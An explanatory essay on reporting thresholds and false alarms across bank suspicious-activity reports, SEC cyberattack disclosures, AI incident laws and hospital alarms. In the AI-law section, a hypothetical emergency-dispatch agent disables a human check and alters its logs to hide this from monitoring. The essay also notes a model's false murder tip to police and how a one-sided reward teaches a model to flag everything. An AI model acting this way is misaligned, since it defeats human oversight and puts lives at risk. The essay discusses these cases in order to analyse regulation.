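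A separate rule requires banks to report any cash transaction above $10,000, suspicious or not. Criminals know this threshold and split their deposits to stay below it. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, explains that this weakness led the government to introduce the SAR in 1996 and to leave "suspicious" vague on purpose. The vagueness keeps launderers from staying just under a known threshold, but it also leaves honest banks unsure which transactions to report.

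### How many reports, and how many are used

FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million suspicious activity reports (SARs) for the year to September 2025, or about 13,000 a day, up from 4.3 million three years earlier. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026), which also cites FinCEN, gives 4.1 million for the calendar year. The periods differ by only three months, which is too short to explain the gap, but both sources show filings rising. Banks and credit unions filed slightly more than half of the reports in the Forvis Mazars figures. Ten institutions filed about 45% of all reports in fiscal year 2024, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024* (2025).

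Investigators search a database that holds these reports, the cash reports and other filings. Staff at 464 agencies can use FinCEN's search tool, and they ran 2.52 million searches in fiscal 2025. Some federal agencies have the data in their own systems and ran another 61 million searches. A search may return hundreds of reports or none, so these totals don't measure how many reports anyone read.

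The criminal investigation branch of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, reported that the main subject was associated with at least one SAR in 79.7% of the cases it opened that year. That percentage would be 100% if banks filed a report on every customer, so a better measure is the share of investigations that began with a filing, which was 11.7%. About nine in ten of those began with a SAR, or roughly 10% of all the branch's new investigations.

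These figures are shares of investigations, but measuring precision requires the share of reports that proved useful. FinCEN's figures for five FBI programmes come closer to that. They include about 20,100 SARs that named people under investigation, or 0.4% of the year's filings. This percentage still doesn't measure precision, because other agencies also use the reports and a report may become useful years later. In a FinCEN survey of about 1,400 users of its search tool, 91% found the data valuable for detecting and deterring crime, but FinCEN warned that low response rates may limit the conclusions that can be drawn.

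### The crying-wolf model

Előd Takáts, then an economist at Princeton, asked what happens when a government fines banks more heavily for missed reports. His model follows a single money transfer through five steps:

1. The transfer is either laundering or legal, and laundering is the less likely of the two.
2. The bank can pay to monitor the transfer. If it does, it sees a signal that is more often right than wrong.
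3. The bank decides whether to file a report, which also costs it something.
4. The government sees only whether the bank filed, and decides how hard to investigate.
5. If the government proves laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank.

The fourth step matters most. A short report can't convey everything a bank knows about its customer, so in the model it conveys only that the bank filed it.

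Suppose a bank handles 10,000 transfers, of which 100 are laundering, and its signal is right 90% of the time. The signal marks 90 of the laundering transfers and 990 legal ones as suspicious. The police have time to investigate 500 transfers, which they choose at random from those the bank reports, or from all transfers if it reports none.

| What the bank reports | Reports | Chance that a reported transfer is laundering | Laundering cases the police find |
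|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | – | 5 |
| Transfers marked suspicious | 1,080 | 8.3% | 42 |
| Every transfer | 10,000 | 1% | 5 |

The police know that 1% of transfers are laundering before they see any report. If the bank reports every transfer, the chance that a reported transfer is laundering is still 1%. The bank's sensitivity is 100%, but the police catch no more launderers than they would without reports.

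A bank would do this if the fine were high enough. It applies the cost rule to its own costs, filing a report when the expected fine for not filing exceeds the cost of filing. Suppose a report costs the bank $100, and any laundering it doesn't report has a one in ten chance of being exposed by other evidence. If we ignore the cost of monitoring, the bank will report the suspicious transfers once the fine exceeds $12,000, and the rest once it exceeds $892,000, even though only one in 892 of the rest is laundering.

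Takáts finds the same pattern in general. If fines are very low, banks don't bother to monitor. In a middle range, they monitor and report only what looks suspicious, and prosecutions peak. Above that range, they report everything, and prosecutions fall back to the same level as under very low fines. Society is then worse off than with no fines, because banks are paying for monitoring and paperwork that help nobody. The middle range exists only if filing is costly enough compared with monitoring. Otherwise, any fine large enough to make banks monitor will also make them report everything.

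His main remedy is to reduce fines, since banks in his model are honest informants rather than criminals to be deterred. He suggests a period without fines for banks with a good reporting record. He also proposes charging banks a fee for each report, so that they pay for making other reports less informative. The government could return the money to the industry as a whole, so that banks would keep the incentive to report less without bearing the full expense.

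Takáts also argues that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, because the government will investigate serious crimes harder, which makes a bank more likely to be caught for a missed report. In the example, if the chance of exposure doubled to one in five, a fine of $446,000 would be enough to make the bank report everything. Cheaper filing has a similar effect, so he expected new technology to increase over-reporting unless the government raised the fee.

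### Does the evidence fit?

Takáts compared the model with American data from 1996 to 2004. FinCEN's fines for neglecting SARs grew from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Filings by banks and similar institutions rose by about 20,000 a year before the September 2001 attacks and by about 45,000 a year afterwards. Prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. In 2005, FinCEN complained of "defensive filing", in which banks reported transactions regardless of how suspicious they were.

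This fits the model but does not prove it, because a few years of national totals can't separate the effect of fines from that of other changes, such as the change in prosecutors' priorities after 2001. Takáts also had to assume that the amount of laundering stayed about the same, and he called the evidence "scattered".

Italian data count against the idea that more pressure always produces worse reports. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks' filings before and after inspections by the authorities. Inspections led banks to file more reports, especially when the authorities followed up, and the increase was not limited to low-quality ones. Since prosecutions in the model first rise with fines and only later fall, it allows for this result if Italian banks were previously under too little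 pressure.

A deeper objection is that real investigators also consult old reports after they have found a suspect by other means. In the model, the government uses a report only once, to decide whether to investigate. Guy Ficco, head of IRS criminal investigation, called the filings "essential puzzle pieces" in a statement quoted in Accounting Today's *IRS-CI uses bank filings in nearly all investigations*. The 37 successful prosecutions nominated for FinCEN's awards in 2025 drew on 16,172 reports of various kinds, an average of 437 each. Many of these reports would probably have looked unimportant on their own. Real SARs also contain a written account of the activity, so a reader with enough time can tell a strong report from a weak one.

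The objection is persuasive for people who search by name, since a thousand irrelevant reports about other customers barely slow them down. It is weaker for people looking for new suspects, because they have to choose among all the reports. The share of investigations that begin with a SAR suggests this second use is less common at the IRS, but it is the one in which a bank can reveal a crime nobody knew about.

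### Changes in 2025 and 2026

American authorities now accept much of the complaint about low-value reports. In October 2025, FinCEN and four other regulators published answers to banks' questions about when they must file (FinCEN, 2025). A transaction close to $10,000 does not require a SAR unless the bank has reason to think the customer is evading the cash-reporting rule. A bank also does not have to review a customer again after filing to see whether the activity has continued. FinCEN had suggested in 2000 that banks file at least every 90 days on continuing activity, and people came to treat this as a requirement for repeat reviews.

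The regulators also confirmed that banks do not have to document a decision not to file a report. This removes a small incentive to over-report, because explaining why a report wasn't filed can take as much work as filing one. But it may also leave examiners with fewer records for finding activity that banks should have reported.

In April 2026, FinCEN (2026) proposed a rule that would let banks move resources from low-risk to high-risk customers. If a bank had set up a proper programme, regulators would be able to take certain actions only over the most serious failures in carrying it out. FinCEN acknowledged that no bank can detect and report every illicit transaction, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements*. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve proposed a matching rule in July,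 and it still described the rules as proposals in late October. These changes resemble Takáts's first remedy, since a bank would have less to fear from missing an isolated case. But FinCEN still imposes large penalties. In August it fined UBS Financial Services $125 million, its largest penalty against a stockbroker under these laws.

Other proposals would raise the dollar thresholds. *Kennedy, Tim Scott introduce bill to cut red tape* (2025), from Senator Kennedy's office, describes a Senate bill that would raise the SAR thresholds from $5,000 to $10,000 and from $2,000 to $3,000, and the threshold for cash reports from $10,000 to $30,000. *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026), from PYMNTS, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that his department was considering higher thresholds that also took into account how long a bank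 had known its customer. Higher thresholds would eliminate many reports about small amounts, but banks would have the same reason to file defensively above them, and none of these measures would charge banks for useless reports.

### How likely is a reasonable suspicion?

Doctors in many American states have a similar duty to report suspected child abuse, usually when they have a "reasonable suspicion". In *Reasonable suspicion*, Levi and Brown (2005) tested whether doctors agree on what this means. They sent an anonymous survey to all 2,051 members of the Pennsylvania chapter of the American Academy of Pediatrics, and 1,249 completed it. The paediatricians imagined a child with an injury that abuse might have caused, and marked how probable abuse would have to be before their suspicion was reasonable.

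| Probability of abuse required | Share of paediatricians |
|---|---|
| 10% to 35% | 35% |
| 40% to 50% | 25% |
| 60% to 70% | 25% |
| 75% or more | 15% |

By the cost rule, a doctor who reports at a 10% chance of abuse treats a missed case as ten times as bad as a review, while one who waits for 75% treats it as only a third worse. Neither experience nor expertise in child abuse made a notable difference to the answers.

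Levi and Brown also found that 85% of the paediatricians were inconsistent in their own answers. They asked how high abuse would have to rank on a list of possible explanations for the injury. A doctor who requires a probability above 50% should require abuse to rank first, because two competing explanations cannot both be more likely than not. But many who required 50% to 60% said that abuse could rank fourth or fifth.

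*Survey on Reporting of Child Abuse by Pediatricians* (Berthold, Clemens and colleagues, 2022) put the same questions to 1,581 paediatricians in Germany, where the law allows doctors to report but does not require them to. The German answers also varied widely, and answers differed more within each country than between the two. Only about 9% of the doctors contacted in Germany took part, so the exact figures are uncertain.

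Both surveys measured the thresholds doctors stated, which may differ from the ones they follow with a real child. Still, the results suggest that a phrase such as "reason to suspect" may not give bank staff a common threshold. A language model instructed to escalate "anything suspicious" would also have to choose a threshold.

### One-sided penalties in training

Developers can accidentally give a model the banks' incentives when they train it to escalate. Suppose the training reward subtracts 50 points for each miss and nothing for a false alarm. Ignoring a matter with a 0.1% chance of being significant then loses 0.05 points on average, while flagging it loses none. The best policy is to flag everything, no matter how well the model can distinguish significant matters from insignificant ones. A smaller penalty for misses would not help, because false alarms would still carry no penalty.

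Subtracting one point for every flag, whether or not it was correct, would move the best threshold to 2%. This penalty works like Takáts's reporting fee. It should reflect the receiver's time and the attention each extra flag takes from the others. If it is too high, the model will learn to flag too few cases instead.

A model trained on banks' past decisions could learn their defensive filing even with a balanced reward. Records of what investigators did with each report would make better labels for false alarms, but not for suspicious activity that banks failed to report.

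## Rules on which cyberattacks and AI failures must be reported

Banks report suspicious customers to the government in confidence, but a listed American company must disclose a serious cyberattack publicly, which may hurt its share price and attract lawsuits. Despite these risks, when the SEC's rule on cyberattacks was new, many companies also reported attacks they had not judged to be material. Newer laws on AI failures also leave it to the company to decide whether an incident is serious enough to report, though most of those reports go to officials rather than the public.

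### The four-day rule

Companies use Form 8-K to announce important events between their regular reports. Since December 2023, Item 1.05 of the form has required them to disclose any cyberattack they judge material under the reasonable-investor test from *TSC*. They must describe the attack's nature, scope and timing, and its actual or likely impact on the business.

The filing deadline is four business days after the company decides that the attack is material, not after it discovers the attack. The rule sets no fixed deadline for that decision, but the company must make it "without unreasonable delay", since it could otherwise avoid filing by never deciding.

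Debevoise's *Lessons Learned* (2025), a law firm's review of the rule's first year, counted 26 companies that had reported attacks under Item 1.05. The median time from detecting an attack to reporting it was 4.5 business days. Companies often don't know what the attackers took that soon, and half of them later amended their reports.

### Why companies reported immaterial attacks

A company that waits to report an attack may later have to explain the delay to the SEC. If it files early and the attack turns out to be minor, it gets some bad publicity but breaks no rule. ComplianceHub (2026), a compliance website, makes this argument about voluntary reports, and it probably explains many of the early Item 1.05 filings too. Banks file defensively for a similar reason, although a public announcement harms a company more than a confidential report harms a bank.

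Some of these companies may also have thought an attack was material for reasons other than money. In July 2024, AT&T reported that hackers had stolen call and text records for nearly all its customers. It filed the report under Item 1.05 but had not determined whether the theft was likely to materially affect its finances. AT&T argued that an attack could be material without having any material impact to disclose, but the SEC's staff disagreed.

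SEC staff had already tried to separate reports of material attacks from other reports. In May 2024 Erik Gerding, who ran the SEC division that reviews company filings, published *Disclosure of Cybersecurity Incidents Determined To Be Material and Other Cybersecurity Incidents* (Gerding, 2024). He asked companies to use Item 8.01, a catch-all for other news, if they thought an attack was immaterial or had not yet decided. He warned that reporting these attacks under Item 1.05 alongside material ones could confuse investors and "dilute the value" of reports about material attacks. He did not want companies to stop making voluntary reports. A company that used Item 8.01 still had to decide whether the attack was material and, if it was, file under Item 1.05 within four business days of that decision.

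If an attack was so significant that the company could judge it material before knowing its impact, Gerding wanted the company to report it under Item 1.05 at once and add the impact later. He also reminded companies to consider their reputation, their customer relationships and the chance of lawsuits, as well as their finances.

The statement had no legal force, but the staff then sent 14 letters to companies that had used Item 1.05, and filings changed sharply. The figures below are Debevoise's counts.

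| | Before the statement | After it, to the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies using Item 1.05 | 17 | 9 |
| Of these, companies naming a material impact in their first report | 2 | 5 |
| Companies using Item 8.01 for a cyberattack | 6 | 28 |

The share of Item 1.05 filers that named a material impact at the outset rose from 12% to 56%. If we treat that share as a rough measure of precision, the filings became a much clearer signal. However, the number of filers is small. The staff also pressed companies in its letters to describe impacts more fully, so some of the improvement may reflect better descriptions instead of better selection of which incidents to report.

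The fee that Takáts proposed for banks' reports would discourage weak reports, whereas Gerding's second label keeps them available and lets readers see which reports the company considers important. The second label, Item 8.01, works only if readers can safely give it less attention, but it also contains some of the most important news that companies publish. Of the 15 types of event with the largest share-price reactions in *Grounded Event Extraction from SEC 8-K Filings with a Fine-Grained Taxonomy* (Dolphin, Dursun and colleagues, 2026), companies reported nine mainly under Item 8.01, including clinical trial results and completed mergers.

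### What 309 filings do and don't show

Dolphin and colleagues used a language model to label 292,984 Form 8-K filings from January 2022 to June 2026 by the events described in them rather than by item number. The model chose from 119 types of event and had to support each choice with a quotation from the filing. It identified 309 filings about cyberattacks, of which only 48 used Item 1.05.

That is 16%, but the comparison is unfair because Item 1.05 did not exist for nearly the first two years. Since the rule took effect, companies have made about two thirds of such filings under other items, mostly 8.01. This implies that roughly 145 of the 309 came after the rule and 165 before it.

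Gerding asked companies to report immaterial and undecided cases under another item, so the two-thirds figure could mean that they are following his advice. It does not show that they are under-reporting material attacks. To find any material attacks among those cases, someone would have to judge each one using what the company knew at the time. Even that would not reveal attacks that companies never disclosed.

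The labels also contain errors. A stronger language model rated 73% of them correct across all event types, but Dolphin and colleagues give no separate figure for cyberattacks. The system may also have missed some filings. Another researcher, Maxwell Block, found 54 reports under Item 1.05 by November 2025, while Dolphin and colleagues found 48 over a longer period.

According to ComplianceHub, Debevoise had counted 29 companies using Item 1.05 and 50 using Item 8.01 by May 2026, with only five using both. Block counted 36 under Item 1.05, so the totals are uncertain. Still, few companies seem to have reported an attack voluntarily and later called it material. Most of the attacks may have been minor. But the companies were judging the seriousness of attacks on themselves, and the managers who explained away large accounting errors show how lenient such judgements can be.

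### The verdict of share prices

Materiality depends on what investors would care about, so their trading could serve as a reference for judging whether an incident is material. *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents* (Block, 2025) found that share prices fell by an average of 3.07% between the last close before an Item 1.05 report and the close five trading days after it. Shares in companies worth less than $2 billion fell by 7.49%, while those in larger companies rose by 0.43%.

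Such a difference is plausible, because the same loss is a larger share of a small company's value. However, Block grouped companies by their market value when he collected the data, after the attacks. A company whose shares had collapsed was therefore more likely to count as small, which could exaggerate the gap. He also did not subtract movements in the wider market.

Fifteen of the 36 companies filed more than once. Block treated each filing as a separate incident, but some of his 54 filings may be updates about the same attack, since half of the companies in Debevoise's review amended their reports. Updates usually contain less news, so including them would make the average reaction look smaller.

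An attack may be material even if the share price stays flat after the company reports it, because investors may have already learned of it from the press. A better test of companies' judgement would compare share price changes after Item 1.05 reports with those after voluntary reports of cyberattacks under Item 8.01. If prices fell as much after the voluntary reports, companies would probably be calling too many attacks immaterial.

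### Pressure to repeal the rule

In April 2026, five financial trade groups asked the SEC to rescind Item 1.05, which was still in force. In SIFMA's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), they argue that Item 8.01, regular reports and the general law of materiality are enough. Repeal would remove the four-day deadline for announcing an attack, but companies would still have a duty not to mislead investors about it.

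The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, has some sympathy for this view. Covington described him as sceptical of the rule in *Preparing for the 2026 Reporting Season in an Evolving Regulatory Landscape* (2025), and expected the SEC's staff to pay it less attention. GableGotwals reported in *A Summary of the SEC's Avalanche of Regulatory Proposals* (2026) that more proposals on company disclosure could follow from October 2026. The SEC does not appear to have changed Item 1.05 by early December.

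### Three laws on AI failures

The SEC has no equivalent of Item 1.05 for AI, but laws in the European Union, California and New York require some AI companies to report serious incidents to officials. The table compares Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act as amended in 2026. Italics mark the words that require the most judgement to apply.

| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
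|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Developers of frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose models | Developers of frontier models |
| What they report | A "serious incident": a system *directly or indirectly* causes death, *serious* harm to health, property or the environment, *serious and irreversible* disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | A "critical safety incident": death or injury from tampering with or theft of a model's weights; death or injury from *loss of control*; harm from a *catastrophic risk*; or a model *deceiving* its developer to escape controls, outside a test, in a way that shows *materially increased* catastrophic risk | Closely follows California's definition |
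| Usual deadline | 15 days after becoming aware of the incident | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred, or learning enough for a *reasonable belief* that it did |
| Shorter deadlines | 10 days for a death; 2 days for a widespread infringement or critical infrastructure | 24 hours if there is an *imminent* risk of death or serious injury | |
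| Start date | Depends on the high-risk rules | January 2026 | January 2027 |

(A model's weights are the numbers that it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run a copy.)

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act was due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), those rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as lifts. Because Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, it will probably have little practical effect before those dates. Under a separate rule in the Act that is already in force, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents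 to the EU's AI Office.

California defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do so in one of several ways, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Even with these thresholds, someone has to estimate how likely harm on that scale has become when none has happened yet.

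### One incident under each law

Suppose a company develops a frontier model and sells an agent built on it that decides which emergency calls a fire service answers first. In 2028 the agent gives a house fire too low a priority, and a resident dies. The company learns of the death on 1 March. On 6 March its engineers discover that the agent had switched off a human check on low-priority calls and altered its logs to hide this from the company's monitoring. Assume for comparison that all three laws apply.

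Under the EU's AI Act, the death probably makes this a serious incident. Software that sets priorities for emergency services is on the Act's high-risk list, and the company must report a death as soon as it establishes or suspects that its system was a cause. A suspected indirect link is enough to require a report, even if the company argues that the fire would have killed the resident anyway. The final deadline is ten days after the company becomes aware of the incident, or 11 March if it first became aware through news of the death.

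In California, a death alone does not make an incident reportable. The company has to consider whether switching off the human check amounted to a loss of control that caused the death, and whether the altered logs show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. An engineer might take the logs as a sign that the model could conceal something far worse, or only as the work of a badly designed agent clearing its queue. If the company decides on 6 March that the incident qualifies, it has until 21 March to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the agent is still dispatching fire engines elsewhere, the danger may be imminent, in which case the company would have to warn an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

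Under New York's definition, the company faces the same questions but must answer them by 9 March, which leaves less time to investigate. A company that is unsure would be wise to report, since none of the three laws appears to penalise an unnecessary report.

The EU's reporting threshold differs from those of California and New York. If the agent had only misjudged the call, without touching the check or the logs, the EU would still require a report, but the two states probably would not. If it had hidden its actions and nobody had been hurt, the EU's Article 73 would probably not apply, but the two states might require a report because their laws cover some warning signs as well as harm. The company must then weigh the probability of a future disaster against its size, much as Basic's managers should have done with their merger talks. The false murder tip that a Claude model sent to the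 Philadelphia police in July 2026 would probably fall outside all three laws, because it caused neither serious harm nor a greater risk of catastrophe.

### Whose harm counts as material?

Reports under Article 73 go to the authorities, not the public, so people who want to know about a company's AI risks often have to rely on what it tells investors. Listed American companies must describe their material risks, including those from AI, in annual reports. The standard they follow is single, or financial, materiality, under which a risk counts only if it matters to investors. Under double materiality, a company must also disclose risks to other people, even if those risks would never cost the company anything.

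Supporters of single materiality argue that serious harm to others eventually hurts the company through fines, lawsuits or lost customers, and so matters to investors too. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this happens with AI. The researchers collected 9,001 incidents from public databases and 18,229 SEC filings by companies that had provided or used the systems involved. Language models sorted the incidents and the risks described in the filings into the same 24 types. For 1,901 incidents, the researchers could check whether the company had disclosed that type of risk beforehand, and whether it afterwards disclosed it in its next regular report or announced the specific incident.

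For half of the incidents, the company disclosed the type of risk neither before nor after the incident. Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation and the concentration of power. For example, Alphabet's filings covered the type of risk involved when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not the type involved when changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%.

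The gap also appears within individual companies, so it does not arise only because different companies cause different harms. Alphabet's filings had disclosed the risk in advance for 66% of its system failures and none of its harms to society. Allmendinger and colleagues also shuffled the types of risk at random among each company's incidents in the same year, to estimate how often companies would disclose each type if the type made no difference. By that estimate, companies would have disclosed the risk in advance for 29% of harms to society, but they did so for 1%.

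One would expect this if companies disclose harms mainly when someone can make them pay. People can sometimes sue a company that violates their privacy, but the public usually can't sue over a decline in the quality of news. But the researchers could not observe what each incident cost the company, so some of the undisclosed risks may have been material to investors. Failing to disclose a risk also doesn't necessarily break the law. Amazon had disclosed the relevant risk before only 8 of its 150 incidents, perhaps because a single AI failure rarely matters to the finances of such a large company.

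Disclosure has increased quickly. The share of incidents whose type of risk never appeared in the filings fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But a general warning counts as disclosure in the study, and almost half of the valid matches rested on a broad sentence about the company's AI as a whole. A company could get a perfect score by listing all 24 risks every year, which would give investors very little information. Companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents themselves.

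The study also leaves out companies that don't file with the SEC, such as OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet. The databases rely on news coverage, so they overrepresent incidents at large, English-speaking companies and miss those that no journalist reported.

Allmendinger and colleagues propose either adopting double materiality or having public authorities hold companies accountable for harm to others, for instance by fining them. Fines would work within the existing American rule, because a harm that costs the company money also matters to its investors. The EU's AI Act already allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for banned AI practices. €35 million might not be material to a company of Alphabet's size, but 7% of its turnover almost certainly would be.

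## Hospital alerts and critical test results

Laboratories, bedside monitors and prediction software all alert hospital staff to possible emergencies, but most of the alerts turn out not to matter. A nurse may have only seconds to decide whether an alarm needs a response, far less than the days a company may have to decide whether an incident is serious enough to report. Because the machines record every alarm, researchers can count false ones much more precisely than they can in banking.

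### Three meanings of "significant"

A difference between two groups of patients is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one so large. *Minimal changes in health status questionnaires* points out that this depends partly on the number of patients. Suppose researchers test a painkiller using a 100-point pain scale, and scores have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 20. An average improvement of 1 point would be statistically significant with 10,000 patients in each group, although few patients would notice it. Even a 12-point improvement would not be significant with only 10 patients in each group.

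Clinical significance depends on whether a difference is large enough to matter to patients. Studies focused mainly on statistical significance until 1989, according to *Approaches for estimating minimal clinically important differences in systemic lupus erythematosus* (Rai, Yazdany and colleagues, 2015). That year, Jaeschke, Singer and Guyatt introduced the minimal clinically important difference, the smallest change in a score that patients perceive as beneficial and that would justify changing their treatment, if side effects and cost are acceptable. Like the reasonable-investor test, this threshold is based on what matters to the people affected.

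Researchers often estimate this difference by comparing scores with an "anchor", a separate measure whose meaning is already clear. For example, they might ask patients whether they feel the same, a little better or much better, and average the change in score among those who feel a little better. But patients may misremember how they felt before. Another method uses only the spread of the scores. *The anchor design of anchor-based method to determine the minimal clinically important difference* lists half a standard deviation as one common choice, which would be 10 points on the pain scale. This is easy to calculate, but *Establishing minimal clinically important differences for the Quality of Life Instrument* notes that it ignores patients' opinions. A single figure can also mislead because, according to *Minimally important difference in cost savings*, the same change may matter more at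 one end of a scale than at the other.

A critical result is a test result so abnormal that the laboratory must immediately phone someone who can treat the patient. It concerns one person's immediate safety, whereas statistical and clinical significance usually describe the effects of a treatment. Critical limits are fixed cutoffs, so a technician can apply them without knowing much about the patient.

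### Critical limits for potassium

Potassium helps control the heartbeat, and a level that is far too high or too low can stop the heart. A normal level is roughly 3.5 to 5 millimoles per litre (mmol/L). Laboratories usually base their limits for critical results on published national standards and adjust them with local doctors, according to *The effect of laboratory critical value reporting on patient management*. In that study, of a large Thai hospital, 1.1% of results were critical. *Analysis of laboratory critical values at a referral Spanish tertiary university hospital* (Arbiol-Roca, Corral-Comesaña and colleagues, 2018) counted 5,723 critical results in six months, or about 31 a day. Potassium accounted for 17.6% of them.

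Limits differ even between hospitals in the same health system. *Baseline assessment of staff perception of critical value practices in government hospitals* compared five hospitals in Kuwait, whose lower limits for potassium were 2.5 or 2.8 mmol/L and whose upper limits ranged from 6.2 to 6.6. A result of 6.4 would prompt a phone call at one hospital but not at the other four. Staff also have to know a limit to follow it. Of the 84 who answered the question, 64 knew their hospital's upper limit, but at the hospital with the 6.2 limit, only 3 of 14 did.

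A potassium limit of 6.5 marks the point where a hospital has decided a phone call is worthwhile, but the risk seems to start lower. *Association between potassium concentrations, variability and supplementation, and in-hospital mortality* examined 53,248 intensive care patients and found the lowest death rate among those whose potassium averaged between 3.5 and 4. Death rates rose even within the normal range. Higher potassium may partly be a sign of other problems, such as failing kidneys, so the study does not show that potassium caused the extra deaths.

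The right limit also depends on the patient. Dialysis removes potassium that failing kidneys cannot, and the level rises again between sessions, so a result of 6.3 just before a session may be expected. The same result in someone who measured 4.2 the day before suggests a new problem. In the intensive care study, the relationship between potassium and death differed for patients who needed a machine to support their kidneys. This supports giving them separate limits but doesn't establish what those limits should be. The Thai study cites recommendations to vary critical limits by age, ward and condition.

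As with the "total mix" in securities law, the significance of a repeat result depends on what doctors already know. If the laboratory phones them about a potassium of 6.8 in the morning and they start treatment, they learn less from a result of 6.6 at noon. Phoning only the first critical result would save many calls. However, *Analysis of Laboratory Repeat Critical Values at a Large Tertiary Teaching Hospital* found that patients in a Chinese hospital who had two or more critical potassium results stayed longer and had worse outcomes than those who had one. Some repeats mean that treatment isn't working, so a laboratory that never phones about them would fail to alert doctors to some of its sickest patients. It could instead phone again if the level hasn't improved as expected.

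### How often bedside monitors sound

Monitors in intensive care track a patient's heartbeat, breathing, blood pressure and oxygen, and trigger an alarm if a measurement crosses a limit. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) covers every alarm recorded from 77 intensive care beds at the University of California, San Francisco, over 31 days. The 461 patients generated 2.56 million alarms. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, an average of 187 per bed per day.

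Four nurse researchers checked 12,671 audible alarms for abnormal heart rhythms against the stored heart tracings and other signals, and judged 88.8% of them false. When two researchers rated the same alarm, they agreed 95% of the time, so the reference judgement was unusually reliable. But one patient, whose heart signal was too weak in most of the sensors, caused 45% of the alarms. The overall precision of about 11% is therefore less representative of a typical patient than the sample size suggests.

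Even a true alarm may not need a response. Ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that starts in the heart's lower chambers, does not warrant drug treatment in hospital if it lasts less than 30 seconds. The UCSF monitors raised 3,861 alarms for it, and 502 were true. Of the true alarms, 334 came from one patient, whose implanted device ended each episode. Of the other 168 episodes, 12 lasted 30 seconds or more. All 12 were life-threatening, and five of the six patients who had them died.

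About one in 320 of these alarms signalled an episode that staff needed to treat. By the cost rule, checking every alarm is still worthwhile if missing one such episode is worse than making 320 checks, which is easy to believe when a miss may mean a death. But the rule works only if nurses give each alarm their full attention, which is hard when each bed produces 187 alarms a day.

Other intensive care units report similar problems. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* cites an average of 350 alerts per bed per day at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore. It also describes a week-long study of a children's unit in which 5.5% of 2,176 alarms led to a change in treatment, 68% were false, and staff had set off the rest while handling the patient or equipment. *Determining Factors of Alarm Fatigue among Nurses in Intensive Care Units* reports that 5% to 13% of monitor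 alarms lead to a clinical response.

### Slower responses

*Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) measured how quickly staff at three Swedish emergency departments confirmed 396,011 alarms. The median time was 11 seconds for high-severity alarms and 132 seconds for low-severity ones. The high-severity median rose by one second for every 128 extra alarms an hour, and the low-severity median rose by one second for every 4.8.

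The two busier hospitals had an alarm about every 30 seconds, compared with every two minutes at the rural one. If the same relationship held between hospitals, those 90 extra alarms an hour would slow the response to a high-severity alarm by less than a second and to a low-severity alarm by about 19 seconds. Staff seem to keep answering urgent alarms quickly while the others wait longer. However, Johansson and colleagues counted all alarms, not only false ones, and measured how quickly staff confirmed an alarm rather than how quickly they treated the patient.

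At worst, nobody responds to an alarm. Drew and colleagues describe a patient at a prestigious American medical center who died in 2010 after repeated alarms for a low heart rate. Nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing them, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

### Tiers, delays and patient-specific limits

The most common remedy is to sort alarms into tiers. UCSF's monitors used three beeps for a crisis, two for a warning, one for an advisory and silent text for the least urgent, so about 85% of all alarms made no sound. The Swedish response times suggest that staff take such labels into account. But tiers help only if hospitals assign alarms to them sensibly. UCSF's monitors gave 4,361 audible warnings in the month for accelerated ventricular rhythm, a condition that needs no treatment. The manufacturer's default for that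 alarm was silent text, but the hospital had raised it.

Patient-specific limits can prevent repeated alarms about a known condition. One UCSF patient had a persistently irregular heartbeat of 130 to 135 beats a minute, just above the hospital's limit of 130, and set off an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days. Drew and colleagues suggest that the nurse could have switched to the manufacturer's defaults, which set the limit at 150 and made the alarm for the irregular rhythm silent. The monitor could still have warned of a much faster heartbeat, but not of a rise from 135 to 145.

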